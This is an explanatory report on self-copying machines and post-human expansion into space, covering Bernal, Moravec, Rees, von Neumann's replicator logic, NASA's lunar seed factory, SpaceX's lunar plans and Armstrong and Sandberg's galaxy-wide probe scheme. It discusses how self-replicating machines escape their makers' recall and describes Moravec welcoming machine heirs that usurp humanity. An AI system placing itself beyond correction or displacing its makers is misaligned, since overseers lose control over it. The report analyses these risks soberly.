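# Machine successors in space and the record of controlling powerful technologies

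## What is post-human expansion, and what does controlling a technology mean?

Post-human expansion is the spread of post-humans from the Solar System to other stars and perhaps other galaxies. A post-human is a being that humans made, or that descends from them, and that differs from them so much that the word "human" no longer fits. It may be biological, mechanical or a mixture. Post-humans that take over humanity's leading place are its successors. No post-humans exist, and no spacecraft has reached another star, but people have written about the idea for almost a century, mostly physicists, astronomers and roboticists. The idea also raises a question that applies to existing technologies, which is how far the makers of something powerful can still control it after they release it.

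### Distances and the speed limit

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is a little over four light-years away, and most stars in the Galaxy are thousands of light-years away.

Relativity limits how quickly anyone can cross these gaps. Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, and each step closer to that speed takes more energy than the last. No signal can travel faster than light, so a message to Proxima and its reply would take more than eight years. A craft moving at a tenth of light speed would take over forty years just to get there.

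### Two kinds of successor

Writers on the subject expect that either intelligent machines or humans altered by genetic engineering and implants will make interstellar journeys. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, the British cosmologist and former Astronomer Royal Martin Rees suggests that the travellers might be silicon-based, or might be organic creatures that no longer die of old age or that can hibernate for the length of a voyage.

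The case for machines starts from what a human body needs. A crew must take air, water, food, warmth and shielding with it, and a machine can do without most of that. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) observed that small probes already cruised the Solar System unprotected, through vacuum, radiation and extremes of temperature. He compared the forty billion dollars that Apollo cost with the one billion that put the Viking landers on Mars. The missions did different jobs, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much cheaper machines are. Rees adds in the Science Museum's *The Future of Spaceflight* that a journey of several years is hardly harder for a robot than the six months to Mars.

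Altering humans would remove some of the obstacles to travelling and living in space. Longer lives or hibernation would make a slow voyage bearable, and changes to the body might let people live in weaker gravity or thinner air. Moravec thought this was a poor option. He called genetic redesign "just building robots out of protein", and protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure.

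The distinction between machines and altered humans may become unclear. Moravec also described an operation in which a surgeon replaces a brain with a computer simulation, about a hundred neurons at a time, while the patient stays awake and checks each step. If the procedure worked, the result would be a machine but, in Moravec's view, still the same person. It could copy itself and travel by laser to any place that already had a computer to receive it.

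### From Bernal to Moravec

People speculated about machines that reproduce before anyone designed one. The chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* traces the idea from Samuel Butler and other late Victorians to the fiction and speculative science of the early twentieth century.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal combined the idea of altered bodies with that of leaving Earth. He imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids and powered by sunlight, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for light and raw material, and eventually a colony would leave for another star. Bernal expected the crossing to take hundreds or thousands of years even at speeds approaching that of light, so travellers with unaltered bodies would set out knowing that only their remote descendants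 would arrive.

Bernal saw two ways of changing the travellers. One was to alter the hereditary material, which he thought slow and "finally limited by the possibilities of flesh and blood". He preferred the other, which was to mechanise the body. In his sketch, the brain sits in a short cylinder, an artificial heart and lungs supply it with blood, and its nerves run to instruments and mechanical limbs. Bernal argued that the two halves of the scheme support each other, because a being that needs little oxygen or food has no use for a globe full of air and is therefore better suited to space than an organic one. Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the book's influence in his novel *Star Maker* (1937), according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*, and later science fiction drew on it for decades.

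Bernal's globes could reproduce by building new globes, but he did not explain how a machine might do so unaided. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of how a machine could copy itself, and a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds is often called a von Neumann probe.

In the one-page report *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how large an old technical civilisation might grow. Industry that expands by one per cent a year grows about a trillionfold in some 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun gives out in 800 years. Jupiter's matter, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick, which Dyson thought enough to live on and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight. The star would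 look dark in visible light but glow in the infrared, at a wavelength of around ten microns, and Dyson wanted astronomers to search for that glow. He said explicitly that he was not predicting that humans would build such a sphere, and he called it "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

A rigid shell around a star would fail in any case. According to a reader's note attached to an online copy of Dyson's paper, the stress in a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be about 2.4 trillion newtons per square metre, more than twenty times what perfectly aligned chemical bonds could bear. The shell also wouldn't stay centred, because the gravity between a star and a uniform shell around it cancels out, so any knock would leave the shell drifting towards the star. *Some Thoughts on Dyson Spheres* (2016) therefore describes a large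 number of colonies on independent orbits. This arrangement is usually called a Dyson swarm, in which many solar collectors circle a star separately and together capture much of its light. A swarm matters for expansion because it could provide the power to launch probes.

Moravec combined these ideas. His 1978 essay describes robot factories in the asteroids that build more robot factories, and their number grows exponentially as long as they reproduce faster than they wear out. Humans would supervise at first, then become unnecessary, and "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny" would inherit the universe. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) gave the idea its best-known form, describing a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been usurped by its own artificial offspring. Moravec welcomed this because he saw the machines as heirs to human culture. The AI researcher Richard Sutton also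 welcomes such heirs, but whether to welcome them is a separate question from whether they will come.

His dates deserve less trust than his reasoning about space. In the 1978 essay, he expected truly smart machines by 2010, based on an analogy between the pace of electronics and that of animal evolution. In *Mind Children*, he moved the date to 2028, forty years after the book's publication.

### Rees's scenario

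Rees has told his version many times since. Unlike Moravec's, it begins with people on Mars. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he argues that government agencies will not send civilians on such dangerous trips, so the first settlers will be privately funded adventurers who accept high risks and perhaps a one-way ticket. By 2100 they may have bases independent of Earth. He expects no mass emigration, because nowhere in the Solar System is as mild as the Antarctic or the top of Everest.

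Mars has the wrong gravity and no breathable air, so settlers have a strong reason to alter themselves and their children. People on Earth, who are already well adapted, have much less reason to do so. Settlers also have more freedom. Rees expects governments on Earth to restrict genetic modification and implants for ethical and prudential reasons, but he writes in *Curtains For Us All?* that pioneers on Mars are "out of range of any terrestrial regulation". In Nautilus' *Humans Living on Mars May Not Be Human for Long*, he expects them to become a different species within a few hundred years.

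Some of these settlers, or their descendants, then adopt electronic bodies and minds, and no longer have a reason to stay on Mars. Rees told the Academy of Achievement that an electronic mind needs no atmosphere and may prefer zero gravity, and that if it is nearly immortal, a long voyage to the stars will not deter it. In *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, he expects the most powerful minds to be in deep space, away from both Earth and Mars, partly because very large structures are easier to build in weightlessness. Over the following billions of years, these minds could spread through the Galaxy. Rees hopes the adventurers succeed, but says he might not want to join them.

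The Martian stage may be unnecessary. Rees sees little practical purpose in sending people into space, since robots keep improving and cost far less. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), he suggests that inorganic intelligence may overtake humans within one or two centuries, and that argument doesn't depend on there being settlers on Mars. If engineers on Earth build such minds first, those minds can leave from Earth. The Mars story is best read as explaining why altered humans might appear there sooner than on Earth. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking that machine successors must begin there.

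### Physics, engineering and motive

All these accounts mix claims of very different quality. The speed of light, the distances between stars, the Sun's output and the mass of Jupiter are matters of physics. Dyson's arithmetic follows from them, and so does the conclusion that machines avoid many of the burdens that space puts on a human body.

Other steps are guesses about engineering. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw rock, moved a mind into a computer or taken a planet apart. Known physics does not forbid these things, but that is weak evidence that people could do them. Authors can easily overlook the difficulty, as Bernal did when he called near-light speeds easy to attain by letting acceleration accumulate. Pessimistic claims can be guesses too. Rees writes that travel to other stars will take longer than a human life even with futuristic propulsion, yet at a tenth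 of light speed the trip to Proxima would take about as long as a working career. His claim is a judgement about what engines people will be able to build, which relativity does not settle.

The weakest claims are about what successors would want. Dyson assumed that population pressure pushes any intelligent species to use all the energy within reach. Bernal thought that people used to living in space would be unlikely to stop before colonising most of the stars. Rees is less consistent. Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, by Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio, says that humans will be unable to fathom the motives of electronic minds, which might lead quiet, contemplative lives. In the BBVA essay, Rees says that post-human intelligence will surely spread far beyond the Earth, then asks whether anyone would have sufficient reason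 to leave the Solar System. If the motives are unfathomable, he has no basis for saying "surely". Physics and engineering can show at most that expansion is possible, but whether it happens depends on the aims of whoever or whatever is able to do it.

### Four senses of control

It therefore matters who sets those aims and whether anyone can correct them later. People use "control" to mean at least four different things.

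- **Prevention** means stopping a technology from being made. A council refuses permission for a motorway, and nobody builds it.
- **Containment** means limiting who has it. A pharmacist keeps morphine in a locked cupboard and hands it over only on prescription.
- **Steering** means directing how people use it. Speed limits and driving tests do this for cars.
- **Recall** means undoing its release. A manufacturer takes back a model of toaster that catches fire.

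A society can manage one of these and fail at another. Most countries, for example, steer cars fairly well but hardly contain them. Recall is the most demanding, because somebody has to know where the items went and be able to reach them, and their number must not grow in the meantime. These conditions hold for toasters but not for a garden plant that has seeded itself across the countryside, because digging up 99% of the plants leaves enough for it to spread again.

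A self-copying probe travelling close to the speed of light is the extreme case. Suppose it travels at 90 per cent of light speed and its makers radio a new order after a year. The signal gains a tenth of a light-year on the probe each year, so it catches up ten years after launch, nine light-years out, and the earliest acknowledgement gets home in year 19. At 99 per cent of light speed, the signal reaches the probe in year 100 and the acknowledgement arrives in year 199. A second craft sent later at the same speed never catches the probe. If the probe has stopped on the way and built copies, every copy has to receive the order and obey it.

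Recall is then practically impossible, and the makers can steer only through what they built in before launch and some very slow messages. Control therefore depends almost entirely on prevention and containment, which have to work beforehand. Centauri Dreams' *Is Interstellar Flight Inevitable?* (2023), which favours exploration by machines, raises the question of "whether we can even prevent it". Bernal, Moravec and Rees each give a reason to doubt that we can.

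Bernal's reason is that a prosperous majority would pay little attention while a minority of scientists altered their bodies and went into space. By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, he wrote, it would be too late to act. He gave his whole scheme about an even chance and named forces against it, including scientists' loyalty to the rest of humanity and their dependence on other people's labour and money. Moravec's reason is competition. He argued in 1978 that if the United States alone halted technological development, it would fall to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. He dismissed a halt by everyone as an unlikely miracle that would end in extinction, but did not consider whether rivals might agree to hold back on a single dangerous technology. Rees's reason is distance, which applies only once a settlement can live without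 supplies from Earth. Until then, whoever sends the supplies has some influence over the settlement.

None of the three tested his doubt against cases in which people tried to control a powerful technology. People have tried for decades to control nuclear energy and genetic engineering through treaties, inspections, laws and voluntary restraint. Unlike uranium, an engineered organism may reproduce, and reproduction is what makes a probe so hard to take back.

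## Can machines build copies of themselves from raw materials?

Von Neumann designed a machine on paper that could make offspring as complex as itself. His discussion of reproduction in *The general and logical theory of automata* opens with an apparent obstacle. To build a copy, a machine would need a full description of the copy and equipment for carrying the description out, so it would seem to have to contain more than its offspring and could only make something simpler than itself. Von Neumann pointed out that living things contradict this, since their offspring are as complex as they are.

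### Von Neumann's design

He imagined the machine in a reservoir where large numbers of elementary parts float, and thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies by collecting parts and joining them. It has a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it, and a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order. The machine also carries a description of all three.

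When the machine reproduces, its constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. This offspring can't yet reproduce because it lacks a description. The copier duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the offspring and releases the offspring.

The machine has to use its description twice, once as instructions to build from and once as text to copy, because a description cannot contain itself. If the constructor had to build everything in the offspring from instructions, those instructions would have to include a description of themselves, which would need its own description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having the description cover everything in the offspring except the description itself. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any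 language.

Cells work in a similar way. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier to the process that duplicates genetic material, some years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) matches each component to its counterpart in the cell. The constructor corresponds to ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA and RNA. The controller corresponds to the proteins that regulate genes, and the description to DNA. Von Neumann warned that the comparison has limits, because a natural gene probably holds general pointers rather than a complete plan.

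He also considered errors in the description. It may include an extra device that the machine builds alongside its copies. An error in that part changes the device but leaves the machine able to reproduce, so all its descendants inherit the change. This is one way the behaviour of a long line of copies could drift.

Von Neumann later worked out a rigorous version for patterns on a grid of squares, and in 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a complete program on a slightly different grid. Their description was about 23 times the size of the machine it described, and each copy took 63 billion steps. The logic therefore works, but it doesn't solve the harder industrial problem of starting from rock, because von Neumann's reservoir supplies finished parts. Copying becomes trivial if the parts supplied are close enough to a whole machine. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*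 (1982) gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete twin.

### A factory that starts from lunar soil

The NASA volume reports a study that engineers and scientists carried out at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. One team designed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed.

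In the team's plan, five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and cast it into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts metals and other elements. Other machines cast and laser-cut these into parts, which assembly robots put together. A canopy of solar cells covers the whole 120-metre-wide site. After a year of setup, the seed makes 100 tons of new machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself.

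The team assumed a copying time of one year as a reasonable working figure, rather than deriving it, and then estimated how much equipment that pace would require. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tons of equipment and from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. A 100-ton seed falls within that range, which the team regarded as tentative evidence of feasibility, though it called its numbers crude estimates.

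Robert Freitas, who co-edited the volume, had already designed an interstellar version in 1980. His probe would travel on an enlarged Daedalus, a design for a fusion-powered starship, with an extra stage to slow it down on arrival. Its seed factory, which NASA puts at 433 tons and Ellery at 450, would land, grow to full size and then build more probes. The fuel would have to come from the atmosphere of a giant planet such as Jupiter. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, object that Freitas gave no concrete architecture to show that his scheme was feasible. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a self-replicating probe as a collection of different robots that can reproduce only as a group.

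NASA's team proposed developing the lunar factory in four stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. The robot would next build other useful objects, then work from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore and soil alone. *Advanced automation for space missions*, a summary of the study, discusses the technologies that would make such missions feasible by the end of the twentieth century. Forty years after the study, Borgue and Hein found that physical self-copying machines still relied on prefabricated parts, so engineers had not got beyond the early stages of NASA's programme.

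### Closure

A system's closure is the share of its needs that it can meet itself. NASA's team applied the idea to matter, energy and information. A factory needs the right materials and parts, enough power to process them, and enough computing to direct the work. If it cannot supply all of these itself, it depends on outside help.

Full closure is difficult because every machine that makes a part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, equipment with 0.9 further kinds. The total is then 10,000 kinds. If the average is 0.99, the total is 100,000, and if it is one or more, the total grows without limit. NASA's team argued that the total must be finite, since industry on Earth makes all of its own machines, but this only shows that closure is possible at the scale of the world economy. The team admitted that nobody knew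 the smallest size that would work, which is why proposals range from Freitas's hundreds of tons to the 30 grams assumed in some calculations about intergalactic probes.

Raw materials raise a similar difficulty. NASA's team calculated that a factory built from only 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. One that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would have to process almost 3,000. In each case, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for 90 per cent closure, so most of the digging would serve to obtain small amounts of rare elements.

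Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable, although for factories that made products other than copies of themselves. Engineers called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", because the factory needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. They include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little. A percentage by mass therefore understates the problem, since a factory that can make 96 per cent of its mass but no computer chips cannot build a working copy without outside supplies.

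Chips are a particular problem because the equipment that makes them is harder to copy than the rest of the factory. Borgue and Hein found that 3D printers for electronics and solar cells were complex and weighed more than 100 kilograms. A probe that carried one would have to copy it too, which would require more mining and more complex manufacturing.

They therefore propose to bring the parts that are difficult to make from Earth. Their probe has a mass of about 70 kilograms, not counting the components it carries for its copies. It collects metal and a carbon-based binder from asteroids, mixes them into a printable clay, and makes structural and mechanical parts with a 5-kilogram printer. The printed parts account for 47 kilograms, or roughly 70 per cent of each copy. The chips, sensors, solar cells and optics come from a stock on board, and copying ends when the stock runs out.

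Copying saves less launch mass than the 70 per cent figure suggests. Without its mining and copying equipment, the same probe would weigh only about 25 kilograms. Each copy needs 21 to 23 kilograms of parts from Earth, depending on whether one uses the rounded percentage or the mass table. It therefore saves 2 to 4 kilograms of launch mass compared with sending an ordinary probe. This explains why Borgue and Hein expect an advantage only for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. Their comparison includes launch costs but not development costs.

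Their design would also have to stay in the Solar System, because it runs on sunlight and asteroids hold too little uranium to make a reactor practical. They thought people on Earth would have to handle some of the navigation, because AI in 2020 could not manage a large mining and manufacturing operation by itself. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so this objection has probably weakened more than the ones about mining in near-weightlessness or printing electronics.

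### Are such machines imminent?

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, is much more optimistic. He wants to replace silicon chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early computers, which a simple factory could make because they need only a handful of materials and far less demanding conditions. Tubes are bulky, so he would arrange them as analogue neural networks, which he expects to need fewer tubes than a conventional digital computer. Every robot consists of motors and structural parts under electronic control, so he argues that a system able to print motors and electronics could go on to make all the rest.

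His laboratory has made progress on the mechanical parts. By 2022 it had built a prototype electric motor largely by 3D printing, although the motor still needed wound coils and some assembly by hand. It had also poured molten aluminium alloy directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing both materials in one component, and used an earlier motor to move two hinged panels. It had not yet printed the components of a vacuum tube.

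This is weak support for the word "imminent". Even with a fully printed motor and tube, Ellery would still have to make a complete set of mines, furnaces, chemical plants and printers that can reproduce one another. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, his earlier paper, calls the need for almost 100 per cent closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue. Computing is also in doubt, because NASA's team estimated that operating its seed would take about 16 billion bits, and nobody has shown that tubes made from lunar or asteroid material could do the job at a tolerable size.

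Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, still calls the technology near-term. He adds that AI built on large language models suits the human social world better than the physical one, because it does not learn by sensing and moving. He would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. His work supports the view that motors and simple electronics are a promising place to start, but it gives no good basis for predicting when self-replicating machines will be built.

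### How missing parts limit growth

People care about closure because a factory that could copy itself completely could grow exponentially. A 100-ton factory that doubled every year would reach 3,200 tons after five years and about 105 million tons after 20.

Growth is slower at first in NASA's own table, which allows a year for setting up and assumes two calendar years for each working year, so that 19 doublings take 40 calendar years and bring output to 52 million tons a year. The team also calculated that if all the existing factories worked together on each new one, new factories would start work sooner and the total would grow about 2.7-fold in each working year. Neither rate of growth could continue for long, because about three billion seeds would cover the entire Moon, and doubling would reach that number in fewer than 32 steps.

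Imports would stop the growth much earlier. During the twentieth doubling the factory has to add 52 million tons of machinery. If 4 per cent of that has to come from Earth, rockets must deliver 2.1 million tons in a single year. Suppose instead that they can deliver 100 tons a year, the mass of another seed. The factory doubles until it needs more than 100 tons of vitamin parts, and from then on it adds the same amount each year. The results after 20 working years are as follows (arithmetic):

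| Closure by mass | Most it can add in a year | Mass after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 tons | 17,600 tons |
| 96% | 2,500 tons | 40,700 tons |
| 99.9% | 100,000 tons | 1.1 million tons |
| 100% | no limit from imports | 105 million tons |

At 96 per cent closure, doubling ends after five years, and the final mass is less than a two-thousandth of what full closure would give. Raising closure to 99.9 per cent helps a great deal, but steady growth still replaces doubling eventually. Continued doubling needs either complete closure or deliveries that double as well.

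A factory might approach complete closure gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes starting with simple equipment that workers on Earth operate remotely, then using its products to make better equipment until the system needs no imports. Its model requires landing as little as 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years. By then, the industry would have a mass of between 156 and 40,000 tons, depending on the assumptions. Such a wide range suggests that the model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a result. The factory must also eventually make its own chips, a problem this strategy only postpones.

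### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has the most ambitious announced plan for lunar manufacturing. In February 2026 it announced that it had acquired xAI, his AI company. David reports in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* that Musk predicted that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI computing. Musk proposed building AI satellites in lunar factories and throwing them into space with an electromagnetic launcher, or mass driver.

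Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk repeated the plan to investors in August, after the launch business lost $542 million in SpaceX's first quarter as a public company. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* quotes him as saying, "It's going to happen." Robots would do the work, according to Dexter (2026) in *Мы собираемся построить заводы на Луне*.

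Existing work is more modest. In June, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* (Grush and Arroyo, 2026) described a rendering of the first AI satellite, with solar panels spanning 70 metres and 120 to 150 kilowatts for computing. SpaceX wants about a million of them in Earth orbit. It plans to make the solar panels in Texas and to make chips with the carmaker Tesla at Terafab, another American plant. The lunar factory is at a much earlier stage. When Musk described it to xAI's staff in February, he gave no engineering plan, cost or timetable (Thubron, *Elon Musk wants to launch AI satellites from the Moon*).

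The mass driver has the firmest engineering behind it. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed one for the Moon in 1974 and helped build laboratory prototypes, which suggested that a track only 160 metres long could launch material off the surface. Robert Peterkin of General Atomics, which works on electromagnetic launchers, told David that a mass driver is better than chemical rockets on the Moon because it can run on sunlight and needs no fuel from Earth.

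Thubron objects that satellites would have to survive about 10,000 times the Earth's gravity (10,000 g), but the acceleration depends on the length of the track. For his launch speed of 3,800 miles an hour (1.7 kilometres a second), it works out to 10,000 g on a 15-metre track, about 900 g on a 160-metre track, and about 50 g on a three-kilometre track. A long track would therefore meet the objection, but somebody would have to build it on the Moon. O'Neill had a much easier cargo in mind than satellites, lumps of ore the size of a baseball.

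Musk's figures for output are harder to defend. He wrote that lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year and "harness a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". Even the lower figure is 25 times humanity's present power use, which Ellery puts at 20 terawatts. Reaching it would take more than three billion satellites a year of the size in Musk's rendering. At a steady 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching one per cent of the Sun's output would still take about four billion years (calculated for this report). The ambition makes sense only if the factories build more factories, but Musk's description of the plan in February mentioned only factories that make satellites.

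Self-copying factories would need chips, and Terafab gives an idea of what making them now involves. Its planned floor area is 100 million square feet, or about nine square kilometres, some 800 times the area of NASA's entire lunar seed (arithmetic). A plant for a small number of chips could be much smaller, but nobody has shown how to build one from lunar soil. Until someone does, chips are a choke point, because they are scarce and everyone who wants a growing factory in space must get them from Earth. Whoever supplies them can stop the growth by ending the shipments.

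## How fast and how far could self-copying probes spread?

Suppose somebody solves the problem of chips, so that a probe can build a complete copy of itself from asteroid rock. The rate at which such probes could spread would then depend mostly on their flight speed, and much less on how quickly they copy themselves.

### Crossing one galaxy

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Michael Hart (1975) argued that a civilisation able to reach nearby stars would soon fill the Galaxy, because each colony would send out ships of its own. He used this to explain why nobody has visited us. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he assumed that ships would travel at a tenth of light speed with no delay at each stop, and found that the wave of colonisation could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years. In that time it would travel 65,000 light-years,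 far enough to reach most of the Galaxy's stars from the Sun.

Stops add to this time, by an amount that depends on how far apart they are. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) note in *Eternity in six hours* that Robert Freitas's interstellar probe would need about 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathers fuel slowly. If probes stop every ten light-years, each flight takes 100 years and each stop 500, so the 6,500 hops take 3.9 million years. If they stop every 100 light-years, the total falls to 975,000 years (own calculation). Both totals are less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

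Even very slow craft would eventually spread through the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams describes a 2022 calculation by Greg Matloff, in which a probe waits until another star passes within a light-year, about once every 500,000 years, and then sends a copy across. The number of occupied systems doubles each time, and 36 doublings give 68.7 billion systems in 18 million years. This estimate is too short, because doubling can continue only while every occupied system has an empty neighbour, and the systems in the middle soon have none. Matloff's solar sail would also fly at about 300 kilometres a second, or a light-year every thousand years, so even without stopping it could cover only 18,000 light-years in 18 million years. The motion of the stars would help to spread the probes, but a more realistic time for Hart's distance is closer to 65 million years. That is still short compared with the age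 of the Galaxy, which is why the calculation matters in explaining why we see no one else's machines.

Such a sail could not leave the Milky Way, however. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that escaping the galaxy from our position requires about 0.2 per cent of light speed, twice the sail's top speed. Reaching other galaxies takes much faster craft, and therefore a great deal of energy.

### Taking Mercury apart

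Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how hard it would be to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Their method, which they called exploratory engineering, considers devices that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. Their two broad assumptions were that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task people can perform.

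Their power source is a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or half a millimetre of iron. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives out in about 80 minutes. The difficulty is to collect that energy before the swarm exists, so Armstrong and Sandberg use a feedback loop. Collectors power the mining, and the mined material becomes more collectors. They assume that:

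- the loop starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable power at Mercury;
- a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, at about nine megajoules a kilogram;
- it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors.

On these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors lifts about 5 million tons in five years, which works out to enough material for some 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Those then lift far more, and the cycle repeats. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

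The result does not depend much on the exact inputs. A simplified version of the loop, with the same energy cost for every kilogram, gives about 36 years, and doubling the processing time to ten years gives about 63 (arithmetic). But the result depends heavily on the assumption of full automation. The calculation tracks energy but not the mines, refineries and launchers, which would have to move more than a trillion tons a second on average in the last four years. Machines would have to build that equipment as fast as the power supply grew and make every part themselves, which is the closure problem on the scale of a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention that Mercury's hot core would need cooling as the digging exposed it, though they suggest that the heat might be useful.

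### A 30-gram replicator and its brakes

Armstrong and Sandberg use "replicator" for the part that copies itself on arrival, and "probe" for the replicator together with its rocket. They take Freitas's design, rounded up to 500 tons, as the heaviest plausible replicator, and then assume a replicator of 30 grams. They support the smaller figure with the example of an acorn, which can weigh one gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They add that a few grams could hold all the data the replicator needs, since DNA stores almost 10²¹ bits per gram.

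An acorn shows that a very small object can start a large structure, but it grows in soil, with air and water. A replicator on a bare asteroid would have to make a computer and a rocket. The replicator's mass greatly affects the resources the project needs, though the project remains possible with the heavier machine.

The probe doesn't carry fuel for the launch, because a fixed launcher in the Solar System accelerates it. But there is no launcher at the other end, so it has to bring a rocket to stop with. The fuel this requires rises very steeply with speed. If *m*₀ is the probe's mass before braking and *m*₁ its mass afterwards, the change in speed is

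Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)],

where *c* is the speed of light and *u* measures how much push the rocket gets from each kilogram of fuel. For fission, Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at about 4 per cent of light speed. Stopping from half of light speed then requires about a million times as much mass at the start as at the end, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-ton probe. Stopping it from 99 per cent with fission would take more than the mass of Jupiter. They therefore match each speed with a rocket that can cope with it and round the masses up:

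| Rocket for braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Farthest reach, in billions of light-years | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column gives the "six hours" of the title. In the fusion case, the probes need about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives out in one hour. The collectors capture only a third of the sunlight, and the launcher turns only half of the power into motion, so collecting enough energy takes six hours. This is not the time needed to launch the probes. To send all 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours, the launchers would have to fire about 70,000 a second.

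With a 500-ton replicator, the times in the same table would be 938 years for fission, 4,390 for antimatter and 11,400 for fusion. These are still tiny compared with the age of the Galaxy, but giving up 11,400 years of power is a very different decision from giving up six hours of it. Nobody knows which decision a society would face, because nobody knows the smallest mass at which a machine can copy itself.

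Even with enough energy, launching a probe would be difficult. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest magnetic launchers, lasers or particle beams. A magnetic launcher as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at about 41,000 times the Earth's gravity to bring it to 80 per cent of light speed. Reducing that to about 400 times would take a launcher a hundred times as long, more than three times the distance from the Sun to Neptune (arithmetic). A laser or particle beam wouldn't need a long track, but it would have to stay aimed at the probe as it moved away.

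### Straight to every galaxy

In most earlier accounts of expansion, including Hart's, probes hop from one place to the next. Armstrong and Sandberg instead send a probe directly to each galaxy. Once a probe is coasting through empty space, reaching a farther target takes more time but no more energy. A route with stops is longer than a straight one, and delay matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Since energy is plentiful once the swarm exists, probes gain little by stopping to collect more.

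On arrival, each replicator would build a Dyson swarm around one star and launch probes to all the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of copying would then reach every reachable star. Covering the same distance in shorter hops would take many more generations. Aiming probes at clusters of galaxies and spreading from there would cut the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand, but would add one more stage.

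With direct flight, all the difficulty is in the journey. The probe has to survive billions of years without stopping for repairs, and its brakes must still work when it arrives.

### Dust

At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive anything weaker and repair the damage, and that anything stronger destroys it. The number of probes to launch so that one can be expected to arrive is

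R = exp(dAρ),

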